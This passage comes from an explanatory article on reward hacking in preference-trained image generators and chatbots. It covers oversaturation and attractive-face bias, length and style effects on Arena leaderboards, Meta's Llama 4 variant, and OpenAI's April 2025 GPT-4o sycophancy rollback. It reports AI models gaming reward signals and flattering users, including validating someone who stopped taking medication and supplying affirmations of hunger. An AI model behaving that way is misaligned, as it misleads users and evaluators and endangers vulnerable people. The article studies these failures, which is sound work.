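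With best-of-n, both cautious methods prevented any visible over-optimisation, even with 12,500 answers to choose from. Simply averaging the reward models' scores did not prevent it when the labels were noisy, because one badly mistaken model can still pull the average up. In reinforcement learning, the cautious methods reduced over-optimisation but needed a small KL penalty (a weight of 0.01) to prevent it. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which also limited the improvement in quality.

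Ensembles fail when all their members make the same mistake. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) reports several such mistakes in ensembles of reward models. Ensembles worked better when their members had differed since the earliest stage of training, before seeing any preference data, than when they differed only in the final stage. Even the better ensembles left some exploitable errors. An ensemble would not help with the brightness bonus, since every member would learn it from the same shoppers.

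Developers can also collect new judgements on the model's latest outputs and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues calculated that this should reduce the fall in quality, assuming every round behaves like the first. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that repeated retraining slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less than the last. Baldo and colleagues retrained their reward model on the bad habits they had found, and training against it still led to over-optimisation.

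Their own method adds penalties during training. Every five steps, a second language model checks 32 scored outputs for suspicious patterns among the high-scoring ones, and can add one penalty to a list. A third model then checks every new output against the list, and each match lowers the output's reward by half a point.

With these penalties, the counselling model finished at 3.80 and the writing model at 60.5. Each result was better than that model's peak without penalties, so early stopping would have missed some improvement. Both models also finished with lower reward-model scores than the ones trained without penalties. The method still depends on the second model identifying a habit and describing it clearly. Replies beginning with "Okay" kept spreading until a penalty explicitly covered that opening.

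## Image generators trained on people's choices between pictures

Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) report in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* that most of the downloadable image generators on Arena now go through some preference training. Arena is a website where visitors vote between pictures from two generators.

People choose between pictures generated from the same *prompt*, the user's written request. Developers then train the generator against a reward model that predicts those choices, as they do with chatbots. They can instead use DPO, pairing the highest-scoring picture for each prompt with the lowest-scoring one.

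### The choices behind the reward models

Popular reward models include ImageReward, PickScore and the HPS series. The amounts of data below come from *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026), a study of generators that fill in missing parts of a picture. Mannering and colleagues describe the instructions.

| Reward model | Data | What people had to do |
|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 137,000 preference samples | Rank four pictures by match to the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness |
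| PickScore | More than 500,000 samples | Click whichever of two pictures they personally preferred |
| HPSv2 | 798,000 choices on 433,000 pairs | Rank four pictures by a mix of personal appeal, match to the prompt and quality |
| HPSv3 | 1.5 million pairs | The same as for HPSv2 |

*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a newer reward model trained on far more data: about 5 million Arena votes from April 2025 to June 2026, covering more than 100 generators.

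People often disagree about which of two pictures is better. Shen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference*, cite agreement rates between raters of 65.7% for ImageReward's test data and 59.7% for HPSv2's, compared with the 50% expected if raters chose at random.

### Which looks score well

Shen and colleagues, led from the Chinese technology company Tencent, list some known flaws in models that score pictures. HPSv2 gives higher scores to reddish tones, PickScore to purple pictures and ImageReward to overexposed areas. These models also tend to give higher scores to smooth pictures with little detail. The team does not measure these flaws.

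*Follow-Your-Preference++* measured some differences using two generators, BrushNet and FLUX.1 Fill. The generators made 16 candidates for each prompt, and a reward model selected the best and worst for direct preference optimisation (DPO). GPT-4 then scored the trained generators' pictures, giving higher marks for brighter light, busier composition and more vivid colour.

BrushNet scored higher after training with HPSv2 than with PickScore for colour (81.3 against 70.6), brightness (79.2 against 73.5) and composition (83.0 against 75.0). For FLUX.1 Fill, the gaps were in the same direction but about a point or less. The researchers give no such scores for the untrained generators, so the gaps may reflect HPSv2 making the pictures more vivid or PickScore making them duller.

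To find out where the difference came from, the researchers took 1,000 pairs from each reward model's training data and had GPT-4 score the winning and losing pictures. In HPSv2's data, winners scored 4.1 points higher for colour, 3.6 for composition and 1.4 for brightness. In PickScore's data, the gaps were −0.2 for colour, 0.2 for composition and 0.0 for brightness.

People do not always pick the more vivid picture in a quick comparison. PickScore's voters, who only had to click the picture they liked, showed no tendency to choose the more vivid one. The reason is unclear, because the two datasets differ in their raters and pictures as well as their instructions. The voters' lack of preference also doesn't explain why PickScore would favour dim pictures, as the researchers believe it does.

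### A training run that ended in oversaturation

In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the downloadable generator FLUX.1-dev to score higher on HPSv2. The generator made eight pictures for each prompt, and training favoured those that scored above the average of the eight.

The HPSv2 score kept rising even after the pictures began to collapse into severe oversaturation around step 160. Papers on image generators, such as *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026), call this over-optimisation *reward hacking*.

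The table shows that other reward models did not detect the problem. The last two rows come from a test in which Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model, checked whether pictures contained what was requested in the prompt.

| Measure | Before training | After training on HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 22.42 | 22.62 |
| ImageReward | 1.27 | 1.34 |
| All requested features | 61.3% | 58.8% |
| Requested style | 83.9% | 75.2% |

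A developer who checked the generator with PickScore or ImageReward would have concluded that it had improved. But its images matched the requested style less well, which suggests that it had begun to produce the look HPSv2 rewards even when users asked for something else.

Wang and colleagues judged the oversaturation from sample pictures, without measuring colour or holding a vote. When they used a different reward model, UnifiedReward, the pictures became unnaturally dark. Preference training can therefore exaggerate looks other than vivid colour, and which look it exaggerates depends largely on the reward model.

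### What people thought of the results

Shen and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev with several existing methods, all using HPSv2.1 as the reward, and had ten trained annotators and three experts rate pictures for 500 prompts. The table shows how often the raters gave the top mark, "excellent".

| Training method | HPSv2.1 score | Excellent realism | Excellent overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.289 | 8.2% | 5.3% |
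| DRaFT | 0.296 | 8.3% | 4.7% |
| DanceGRPO | 0.297 | 5.3% | 3.7% |
| ReFL | 0.298 | 5.5% | 3.1% |

Raters considered fewer pictures excellent overall when the reward score was higher. DanceGRPO, for example, often added too much gloss and hard highlights along edges.

This is good evidence that the reward model's scores no longer matched people's judgments. It is not evidence that people's quick choices differ from their considered preferences, because the raters noticed the faults without spending a long time with the pictures. Asking people to choose between pictures from the old and new generators might also have revealed the problem. However, the raters had training, and ordinary users might object less to glossy pictures.

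### Lee's comparison of DALL-E 2 and Midjourney

Linus Lee's argument about comparing outputs and comparing worlds came from his use of image generators. In 2024, he compared DALL-E 2, already an old system, with Midjourney v6, the most capable one he had used, after making a few hundred pictures with each.

Lee found DALL-E 2's colour and contrast more surprising than Midjourney's. Its pictures usually had a single subject, and it interpreted vague prompts inventively. Midjourney filled every part of the picture with detail, used colour more uniformly and interpreted prompts literally. When he gave Midjourney a picture as a style reference, it copied the style but still produced dense detail and concrete subjects. He noticed similar tendencies in Stable Diffusion XL, Google's Imagen models and DALL-E 3.

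Lee attributes much of the difference to preference training, which DALL-E 2 never had. But he says two other differences could also matter. The systems learned from different collections of pictures, and DALL-E 2 works directly on pixels, while the others work on a compressed version of the picture that may limit their range of colours. He says none of this is rigorous, and a comparison between two commercial products cannot show how much each of the three differences contributes.

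The experiments by Wang, Shen and their colleagues avoid this problem because each compares the same generator before and after preference training. The original training data and the architecture stay the same, so preference training must have caused the change. The experiments show that preference training can exaggerate a look, but not that it made Midjourney differ from DALL-E 2. FLUX.1-dev got top marks for realism on only 8.2% of prompts before the Tencent team began work on it, so its artificial look had some earlier cause.

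### Attractive faces and the loss of variety

Mannering and colleagues traced one exaggerated quality, the attractiveness of faces, from people's choices through to the generator. They asked 47 people to rank sets of four faces and told them that all the faces were AI-generated, though two in each set were photographs of real people. They then compared how each participant ranked those two photographs, which should have been equally realistic.

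People tended to give a higher rank to the face they found more attractive, even when told to judge image quality (p = .0018). The tendency was stronger when the instructions asked for their aesthetic preference (p = .028 for the difference).

The researchers then edited 100 photographs to strengthen or weaken one facial feature at a time, and scored them with five reward models trained on human preferences. The correlation between the strength of the "attractive" edit and the score was 0.68 for HPSv2.1, 0.64 for PickScore, 0.52 for HPSv3 and 0.49 for MPS. It was 0.30 for ImageReward, whose instructions to raters put the least emphasis on personal taste.

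Finally, they trained two generators, one on HPSv2.1 and one on PickScore, and made 5,000 pictures after each of three rounds. Average attractiveness, as estimated by another model, rose with training in both generators. The faces also became noticeably younger and more female.

The faces also became less varied in estimated attractiveness, as the standard deviation of the estimates shrank during training. Part of this decrease is an artefact, since estimates close to the top of a scale have little room to differ. The shift in age and sex is clearer evidence of a narrower range, but only for faces. Measuring variety in general would require making many pictures from each prompt before and after training, then comparing how much they differ in subject, composition and colour.

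Reward models can also work against users who want something unusual. Mannering and colleagues asked the generator PixArt-α for "a photo of an unattractive face", and its pictures averaged 0.15 on an attractiveness scale from 0 to 1. They then adjusted the random noise from which the generator starts so that the reward model HPSv2.1 would score the pictures higher. Average attractiveness rose to 0.87 with the same prompt. In *Position: Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) report that reward models gave low scores to pictures that faithfully followed prompts for unconventional styles, and scored historically important artworks far below AI-generated images.

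### Cancelling a reward model's fixed tastes

Shen and colleagues' remedy, SRPO, scores each picture twice, once with words for a quality they want, such as "realistic", added to the prompt, and once with words for something they don't want. The reward is the first score minus the second.

In an invented example, a picture scores 0.30 as a realistic photograph and 0.28 as computer graphics, and the reward is the difference, 0.02. If a red tint adds 0.01 to both scores, the reward is still 0.02, so the generator gains nothing by adding the tint. Subtracting one score from the other can therefore remove the effect of a preference that doesn't depend on the prompt.

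The team also changed which part of the process they trained. FLUX.1-dev makes a picture by removing noise in steps. The early steps settle the overall structure, and the later ones refine texture and colour. Earlier methods trained only the later steps, where it is easy to raise the score through colour and gloss. In a separate test, annotators flagged many more pictures as oversaturated, too smooth or lacking detail when the model was trained on the last quarter of the noise levels.

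Training with SRPO raised the share of pictures that people rated excellent from 8.2% to 38.9% for realism and from 5.3% to 29.4% overall. The score from the reward model HPSv2.1 stayed at 0.289, so it did not reflect the improvement people saw. The SRPO team ran the ratings itself and had trained for realism, one of the qualities the raters judged.

SRPO can also train a generator towards a chosen style, but this works best for styles that are common in the reward model's training data. Adding "cyberpunk", a word that is rare in that data, brought little improvement. Shen and colleagues report that their model also beat a version of FLUX.1 that the company Krea adapted for better aesthetics.

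### Changing how training uses the scores

Wang and colleagues attribute oversaturation partly to how training scales the scores. The usual method subtracts the group's average score from each picture's score, then divides by the group's standard deviation. If four pictures in a group of eight score 0.31 and the other four score 0.29, the results are +1 and −1. If they score 0.301 and 0.299, the results are the same, so a difference a tenth the size affects training just as much.

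One method replaces scores with win rates. A model compares every pair among eight pictures, and each picture's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. Training this way produced no visible drift towards oversaturation or darkness, and the pictures included 69.5% of the requested features, up from 61.3%. Calculating the rewards took 7 seconds per step instead of 3.

Part of this gain came from using a different reward model. But when the researchers kept UnifiedReward and only converted its scores into win rates, the drift towards darkness still shrank considerably. It is not obvious why, since a tiny difference in score can still decide which picture wins. It may help that win rates limit how far one extreme picture can stand out from the other seven.

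### Combining and correcting reward models

Another remedy is to combine reward models that score pictures differently. *Follow-Your-Preference++* ranked each picture under nine reward models and averaged the ranks. GPT-4 scored the quality of the results out of 100.

| Training | BrushNet | FLUX.1 Fill |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.4 | 83.9 |
| HPSv2 | 79.9 | 84.7 |
| PickScore | 82.7 | 84.2 |
| Nine models combined | 82.2 | 84.6 |

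BrushNet's pictures were already vibrant and gained more from PickScore, while FLUX.1 Fill's were plain and gained more from HPSv2. This fits the inverted U from the phone photographs, where extra brightness improves a dull picture but spoils one that is already bright. The combination came a close second for both generators, so a developer could use it without knowing whether a generator's pictures tend to be vibrant or plain. In an earlier version of the study, *Follow-Your-Preference* (Shen, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), 30 volunteers compared a FLUX.1 Fill model trained this way with eight other systems, and it won more often than it lost against each of them.

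Combining rewards worked less well elsewhere. Wang and colleagues added a second reward for matching the prompt, which reduced the oversaturation from HPSv2 but did not remove it. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also found that combinations help only partly, because many reward models give high scores to pictures with visible defects. In the same study, adding a small model trained to penalise such defects made pictures more realistic in several training set-ups.

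Developers can also try to prevent a reward model from learning to favour features such as saturation. The team that used the 5 million Arena votes randomly changed the brightness, contrast and saturation of the pictures while training the reward model. This weakens the link between a picture's saturation and the vote it received, so the model is less likely to learn to reward saturation. The team also penalised reward hacking that it had already observed.

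A known bias can be easier to subtract afterwards. Mannering and colleagues adjusted each score for the attractiveness of the face. For pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5, this reduced the correlation between attractiveness and the HPSv3 score from 0.33 to 0.09. They tested the corrected scores but did not train a generator on them.

Midjourney also offers personalisation, which could help where people have different tastes. But a profile built from someone's quick choices would still reflect any tendency to favour eye-catching pictures.

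### Comparing newer generators

Lee's comparison is too old to describe the generators of 2026, and reward scores are a poor way to update it. Mannering and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion 1.5, from 2022, for an attractive face and GPT-Image-2, from 2026, for an unattractive version of the same face. The reward model HPSv2.1 scored the older system's picture higher, at 0.30 compared with 0.26, even though that picture had visible defects.

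Public votes have a similar weakness, because a generator could climb a leaderboard by making people better looking. In a simulated contest based on participants' rankings, attractive AI-generated faces finished 124 Elo points ahead of less attractive real photographs, equivalent to winning about 67% of the time. When the real faces were more attractive, they led by only 12 points, though the difference in attractiveness was also smaller.

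Newer generators seem better at changing their usual look when asked. In Wang and colleagues' test of models available in 2025, GPT-4o produced the requested style 99% of the time, compared with 85% for FLUX.1-dev and 87% for the older Stable Diffusion XL. Someone who dislikes a generator's usual look can ask for muted colours or an ordinary face, just as a television owner can switch to Cinema mode. But most of Lee's prompts were only a few words long, and a short prompt leaves most of these choices to the generator.

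## Length and formatting on chatbot leaderboards

Arena, the website that ranks image generators by public vote, began in 2023 by ranking chatbots. It was first called Chatbot Arena, then LMArena. A visitor types a question, sees answers from two unnamed chatbots and votes for the better one before the site reveals their names. Developers advertise their leaderboard rankings, so they have good reason to learn what voters like.

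### From votes to ratings

Arena's *FAQ* explains that only votes cast before the names appear count towards the ranking. The site turns them into ratings with the Bradley-Terry rule, on a scale like the one for chess players. If one chatbot's rating is G points above another's, its chance of winning a vote is:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^(−G/400))

A gap of 100 points means the higher-rated model is expected to win 64% of the time. The brighter screen's lead of 0.4 in the earlier example would be about 70 points on this scale.

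Chatbots near the top of a leaderboard often have similar ratings. Using votes released in July 2025, LMArena's *Arena-Rank* rates the first chatbot 1124 and the tenth 1061, so the first would beat the tenth about 59% of the time. A habit that wins a few extra votes in every hundred can therefore move a chatbot up several places.

### How much length and formatting help

LMSYS, the research group that started the leaderboard, estimated the effect of such habits in *Does style matter?* (2024). For each pair of answers, the group compared the length in *tokens* (words or parts of words) and the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. It then divided each difference by the two answers' total. A difference of 20 tokens therefore counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520.

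LMSYS then added these differences to the regression that produces the ratings. The coefficients in the table show how much each feature helps when two chatbots are otherwise equally strong. The emoji figure comes from LMArena's later analysis, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025). The percentages assume the usual convention that one unit of each feature is one standard deviation.

| One unit more of | Coefficient | Chance of winning |
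|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 56.2% |
| Lists | 0.031 | 50.8% |
| Headings | 0.024 | 50.6% |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 50.5% |
| Emoji | −0.004 | 49.9% |

Length matters far more than any other factor here. One unit is worth about 43 rating points, or two thirds of the gap between first and tenth place in the July 2025 votes. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, presumably because long answers tend to contain more lists. Looking at formatting alone would therefore overestimate its appeal.

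Very cheerful answers beat neutral ones in 64% of votes, but the coefficients for tone were small (0.03 for very cheerful, −0.03 for neutral) once the regression controlled for length, formatting and the strength of each chatbot. Most of the cheerful answers' lead may come from their length, or from stronger chatbots tending to be cheerful.

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) also found a strong link between length and votes, on a separate voting platform. People using a chat application occasionally compared their current chatbot's answer with another's. An answer 2,000 tokens longer than its rival won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. These are raw figures, so they partly reflect which chatbots write long answers.

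Scale AI's users also tended to prefer answers that took longer to load. The company suggests that people read the delay as a sign of careful thought. If so, the delay raises an answer's votes without improving the answer, although slow chatbots may also differ in ways the regression didn't account for.

### Subtracting the effect of style

*Style control* uses these coefficients to estimate how chatbots would rank if their answers had the same length and formatting. Suppose chatbot A wins 45% of its votes against chatbot B, and its answers are one unit shorter. A 45% win rate corresponds to a score difference of −0.20, to which the shorter answers contribute −0.25. If the answers were the same length, A would lead by 0.05 and win about 51% of the time.

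When LMSYS applied style control to its leaderboard in August 2024, several chatbots changed places.

| Chatbot | Ordinary rank | Rank with style control |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest version) | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 |

GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini are small, cheap models that had tied with much larger ones. Style seems to explain much of their success, but not the leader's.

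Style control could also overcorrect. A long answer may win because it shows its working or covers a point the short one missed, and style control can remove credit for that too. LMSYS acknowledges the problem and proposes randomised trials. Loudness normalisation avoids it by letting people hear two songs at the same volume, whereas Arena's voters still see answers of different lengths.

AlpacaEval, an automatic test in which a language model judges answers in place of people, needed a similar correction because developers learned what kinds of answers it scored highly. Lambert cites a paper from April 2024 that reported a model with 7 billion parameters beating GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, though the model did not outperform GPT-4 in real use. Such results led AlpacaEval to adjust its scores for length. The adjustment is based on the difference in tokens rather than the proportional difference,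 and it levels off when the gap is very large, so adding words to an answer that is already far longer than its rival changes the adjustment little.

### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released its Llama 4 models in early April 2025 and announced that one of them, Maverick, had a rating of 1417 on LMArena, which put it in second place. According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, Maverick's rating was slightly below that of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and above that of GPT-4o.

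The rating was for what Meta called an "experimental chat version". People soon noticed that the Maverick on LMArena behaved very differently from the one they could download. Lambert describes the experimental version's answers as long, full of emoji and relentlessly enthusiastic. He criticises Meta in Interconnects' *Llama 4* for not releasing the model behind its headline result.

AiNews reports that a Meta spokesperson called the experimental version a chat-optimised variant and said the company often tries several variants. Separately from the accusation about the two versions, the Meta executive Ahmad Al-Dahle denied a rumour that the company had trained its models to do well on particular benchmarks while hiding their weaknesses (Birchtree's *Meta got tricky with LLM benchmarks* reproduces part of the coverage).

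In a statement that Willison (2025) quoted on 8 April, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena released more than 2,000 of the model's contests for people to inspect, promised to rank the public version and changed its rules.

By 12 April the public version stood 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The fall of 30 places is less dramatic than it sounds because, as The Decoder notes, small differences in score separated many of the chatbots. The public version lacked the style that voters rewarded, but it was still a respectable model. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* places it 15th of 101 models at its release on an index that combines many benchmarks.

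The experimental version still ranked ninth, without style control, in the votes that LMArena released in July 2025. In LMArena's analysis of tone, it and Grok-3 fell in the ranking once the regression allowed for style and sentiment, while the plainer Claude 3.7 rose. Its emoji may have mattered less than people thought, since emoji had almost no effect across the leaderboard, and length is a more likely explanation. Nobody asked the voters whether they still liked the experimental version after using it for a week, so the episode doesn't show that their considered preference was different.

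### Testing many versions in private

Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a paper by Singh and colleagues, argued that LMArena's rules favoured large companies. The team included researchers from Cohere Labs, Princeton and Stanford (Willison, *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, 2025). They found that companies could test many unreleased variants on the site and disclose only the best result. Meta had tested 27 before launching Llama 4. They also objected that large companies got far more data from the votes, which they could use to train their models for the leaderboard.

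Its simulations showed that the best score rises with the number of variants tested. One of the two reasons is luck. Suppose a company submits identical copies of a chatbot, and chance gives each measured rating a standard deviation of 4 points, which was typical for the leading chatbots in the July 2025 votes. On average, the best of 10 copies will score about 6 points too high, and the best of 27 about 8 points too high. Fresh votes would remove this advantage.

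Now suppose the variants really differ in how much voters like them, with a standard deviation of 30 points. The best of 27 will be about 60 points above the average variant, and its lead will persist in new votes. The company has used the site to select the variant that voters there like most. This variant is a real improvement if voters reward good answers, but if they reward length, the company has exploited their tastes.

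Arena defends private testing in its FAQ, saying that AI companies already test many variations privately and that testing them on the site gives the public a say. It adds a score to the leaderboard only if the company releases that particular model and the model meets Arena's rules. In September 2025, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site began marking the scores of privately tested models as "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive after release. The new votes help correct scores that were high by luck, but a company can still choose the variant that voters like best.

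The critics had interests of their own. A press report, *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, points out that Cohere sells models that don't appear to rank very highly on the leaderboard. Scale AI, an Arena competitor, has adopted stricter rules. It lists only publicly available models and does not share the preference data behind its rankings with outsiders.

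### How reward models pick up the taste for length

A reward model trained on votes like these will learn to reward length, because length helps predict the votes. If the longer of two otherwise equal answers wins 56% of the time, an accurate reward model scores it about 0.25 higher. Preference training can then exaggerate the difference. Under the idealised formula used earlier for colourful pictures, with k = 10, a model that starts out giving long and short answers equally often would end up giving long ones 92% of the time.

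Lambert thinks RLHF tends to make answers longer because developers train models to match the average rater, who sees a longer answer as more thorough and trustworthy. He calls length the surface feature that training rewards most and the easiest one to over-optimise.

Lambert also compared three open models before and after preference training, using the same 16 prompts. Before training, the models tended to write one solid block of prose. Afterwards, they kept the same facts but put a definition first and added headings and numbered lists, which he considers easier to read. Some of what preference training adds is therefore useful, even if it would also win votes from people who only skim.

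In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji asked crowd workers, experts and language models to judge deliberately flawed answers. The raters preferred answers with factual errors to ones that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Another paper, *Style Outweighs Substance*, found that the preferences of language models used as judges did not correlate with more concrete measures of alignment.

In July 2026 Arena introduced AutoEvals, which rank chatbots with reward models trained on millions of its users' votes (Arena's *Product Changelog*). These rankings may reflect the voters' preference for longer answers unless Arena corrects for it.

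### Whether votes still carry information about quality

Succinct models can also do well with voters. Lambert notes that people widely credit Llama 3's good results on the leaderboard to its personality, which was more succinct than that of other models at the time. People also seem harder to fool than automatic judges. Lambert says that training a model to do well with an automatic judge raises its score on tests like AlpacaEval more than its standing with Arena's human voters.

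In a draft paper, Caoui, an economist at the University of Toronto, estimated what users value in chatbots. He attributes 61% of the average user's gain from better models to improvements in the models' intelligence, and the rest to other features. For coding, intelligence accounts for 71%. On this estimate, users care about more than style, and they care most about ability when a task is technical.

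But votes can only reflect differences that show up in answers to the questions users ask. Scale AI compared versions of Claude that answer directly with versions that think at length first. Thinking helped on difficult questions but had little effect on easier ones, and most questions from Scale AI's users needed no more than a high school or undergraduate education. Style can influence the vote more when both chatbots answer correctly.

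Voters can't easily check accuracy. In July 2026, Arena checked more than 2 million claims from its users' conversations and found a weak positive correlation between a chatbot's accuracy and its popularity. Most of the top chatbots scored lower as Arena gave accuracy more weight. In ordinary text conversations, 87% of the claims were true, and an answer contained about five claims on average. If errors are independent, an answer with five claims has about a 50% chance of being entirely correct, and one with ten claims has about a 25% chance. A longer answer can therefore look more helpful while being more likely to contain an error.

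Arena now offers an optional ranking that weights accuracy at 25% and votes at 75%. It compares the average accuracy of the claims in each answer, so length alone doesn't lower an answer's score. Declining to make a claim doesn't lower a chatbot's accuracy score either, though the chatbot will probably lose votes. This method measures inaccuracy directly, whereas style control assumes that long or heavily formatted answers hide a fault.

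Arena has also corrected for voting habits unrelated to the answers. In September 2025 it began removing votes from people with statistically abnormal voting patterns. In May 2026 it started counting votes from contests that interrupt ordinary chats, after adjusting for two biases: voters favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured chatbots made by the same company as the chatbot they had been using. Search is an exception to style control. In August 2025 Arena returned to ratings without it there because style affected search votes differently, and it wanted to study the difference first.

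By mid-2026, Arena had more than 10 million monthly users, over 82 million votes and an annual run rate of $100 million. It sells evaluations to AI developers, including companies whose models it ranks. It has also begun to rank *agents*, models that carry out tasks in several steps, using signals such as whether users download the resulting files, ask for another attempt or have to correct the agent. In October 2026 it added an index of agents' unauthorised actions, false attributions and claims to have finished work they had not done. A user who downloads a file has at least seen the result of the task, so they have more evidence to judge by than someone choosing between two answers they have just read.

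## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. It withdrew the update within days because the model flattered people too much. This fault is called *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. OpenAI then explained in some detail which approval signals it had used to train and test the update, a disclosure that companies rarely make.

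### From release to rollback

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. That night OpenAI changed the *system prompt*, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation, to reduce the problem quickly. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

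Users had started complaining straight away. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that one user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, on OpenAI's forum, complains that the model called people brilliant, visionary and sometimes divine.

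Other answers were more worrying. Sean Goedecke, in *Sycophancy is the first LLM "dark pattern"*, mentions Twitter posts in which ChatGPT agreed with people who believed that God had sent them as prophets, or that they were right to stop taking their medication. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg report about a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, which ChatGPT supplied.

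The examples don't show how often the model behaved this way, because people share the most absurd answers they get and some of these users were deliberately testing it. But OpenAI agreed that the problem went beyond flattery, and said the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged people to act impulsively.

### OpenAI's two explanations

OpenAI published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, in the week of the rollback. The company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight and to let users choose among several personalities. Willison called the post "relatively thin" and much preferred the longer one of 2 May.

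The longer post explains that OpenAI combines several reward signals when it trains an update with reinforcement learning. They reflect, for example, whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. Engineers choose how much weight to give each signal.

The April update added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It also included fresher data and changes to the model's memory. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company's "early assessment" was that together the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI did not say what that signal was.

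OpenAI still considers thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But it acknowledged that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. Memory, the feature that lets ChatGPT use details from a person's earlier conversations, had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but the company had no evidence that it did so generally.

Goedecke quotes a different explanation involving memory from Mikhail Parakhin, whom he describes as an AI insider. Parakhin recalled that when his team first launched a memory feature, it planned to let people read the profiles the system had written about them. People reacted badly to entries such as "Has narcissistic tendencies", so the team hid the profiles. He says this led to the "extreme sycophancy RLHF". By his account, developers deliberately made the model gentler because people could not bear candid descriptions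 of themselves. This is one person's recollection in a tweet, and OpenAI gives no similar explanation in its posts.

The two OpenAI posts are also hard to reconcile on whether using thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in training was new. The short post describes the clicks as already part of how the company taught its models. The long post calls the reward based on them "additional", which Goedecke takes to mean that OpenAI had never used the clicks in reinforcement learning before. Both could be true if the company had previously used them in another way, such as to select example answers.

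### How a small extra reward can change the winning answer

Suppose a user describes a poor business plan, and the model can give either a frank answer or a flattering one. Training adds up two rewards:

total reward = main reward + w × thumbs reward

The main reward is 0.70 for the frank answer and 0.62 for the flattering one, and the thumbs reward is 0.40 and 0.80 respectively. These numbers are invented because OpenAI has not published the real ones. The last column uses the idealised training formula from the colourful-pictures example, with k = 50 and a model that initially gives each answer half the time.

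| Weight of the thumbs reward (w) | Total for the frank answer | Total for the flattering answer | Flattering answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 2% |
| 0.1 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 12% |
| 0.2 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 88% |

The frank answer scores 0.08 higher on the main reward and 0.40 lower on the thumbs reward, so the flattering answer has the higher combined score once w exceeds 0.08/0.40, or 0.2. In the bottom row, the model flatters almost nine times out of ten, even though the main reward still has more than three times the weight of the thumbs reward.

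By the same arithmetic, two changes that each look safe can cause trouble together. If w is 0.15, the frank answer stays ahead by 0.02. If engineers halve the main reward without adding the thumbs reward, it stays ahead by 0.04. If they do both, the flattering answer leads by 0.02. OpenAI often tests many small adjustments separately before combining them into one model, so it could miss this kind of problem until the combined model was ready.

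A reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would probably favour the correct answer to a maths problem, as the other rewards already do, so adding it would change little. A model can therefore become much more flattering about people's plans while its scores in maths and programming stay the same.

### Why the release checks missed it

OpenAI runs several kinds of checks on each candidate before release. The table combines OpenAI's account with one detail from Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who report that the candidates in the A/B test were those that scored highest for intelligence and safety.

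| Check | What it covers | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Prepared tests of mathematics, programming, conversation, personality and usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | Among the best of the candidates |
| Expert testers | Long conversations with the model, known inside the company as "vibe checks" | Some felt that the model was slightly off |
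| A/B test | Thumbs clicks, side-by-side choices and patterns of use in a small group of users | Users seemed to like it |

None of these checks measured sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time, and its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, discourages sycophancy. Researchers at the company were also studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work was not yet part of the release process. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that Anthropic, a competitor, had developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022.

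Another reason the A/B test was a poor check on this update is that it counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, as the new reward did. If training had taught the model to earn thumbs-up clicks by flattering people, the test would have recorded more of them and the update would have looked like an improvement. Anthropic's check for over-optimisation, which uses two reward models, has the same weakness.

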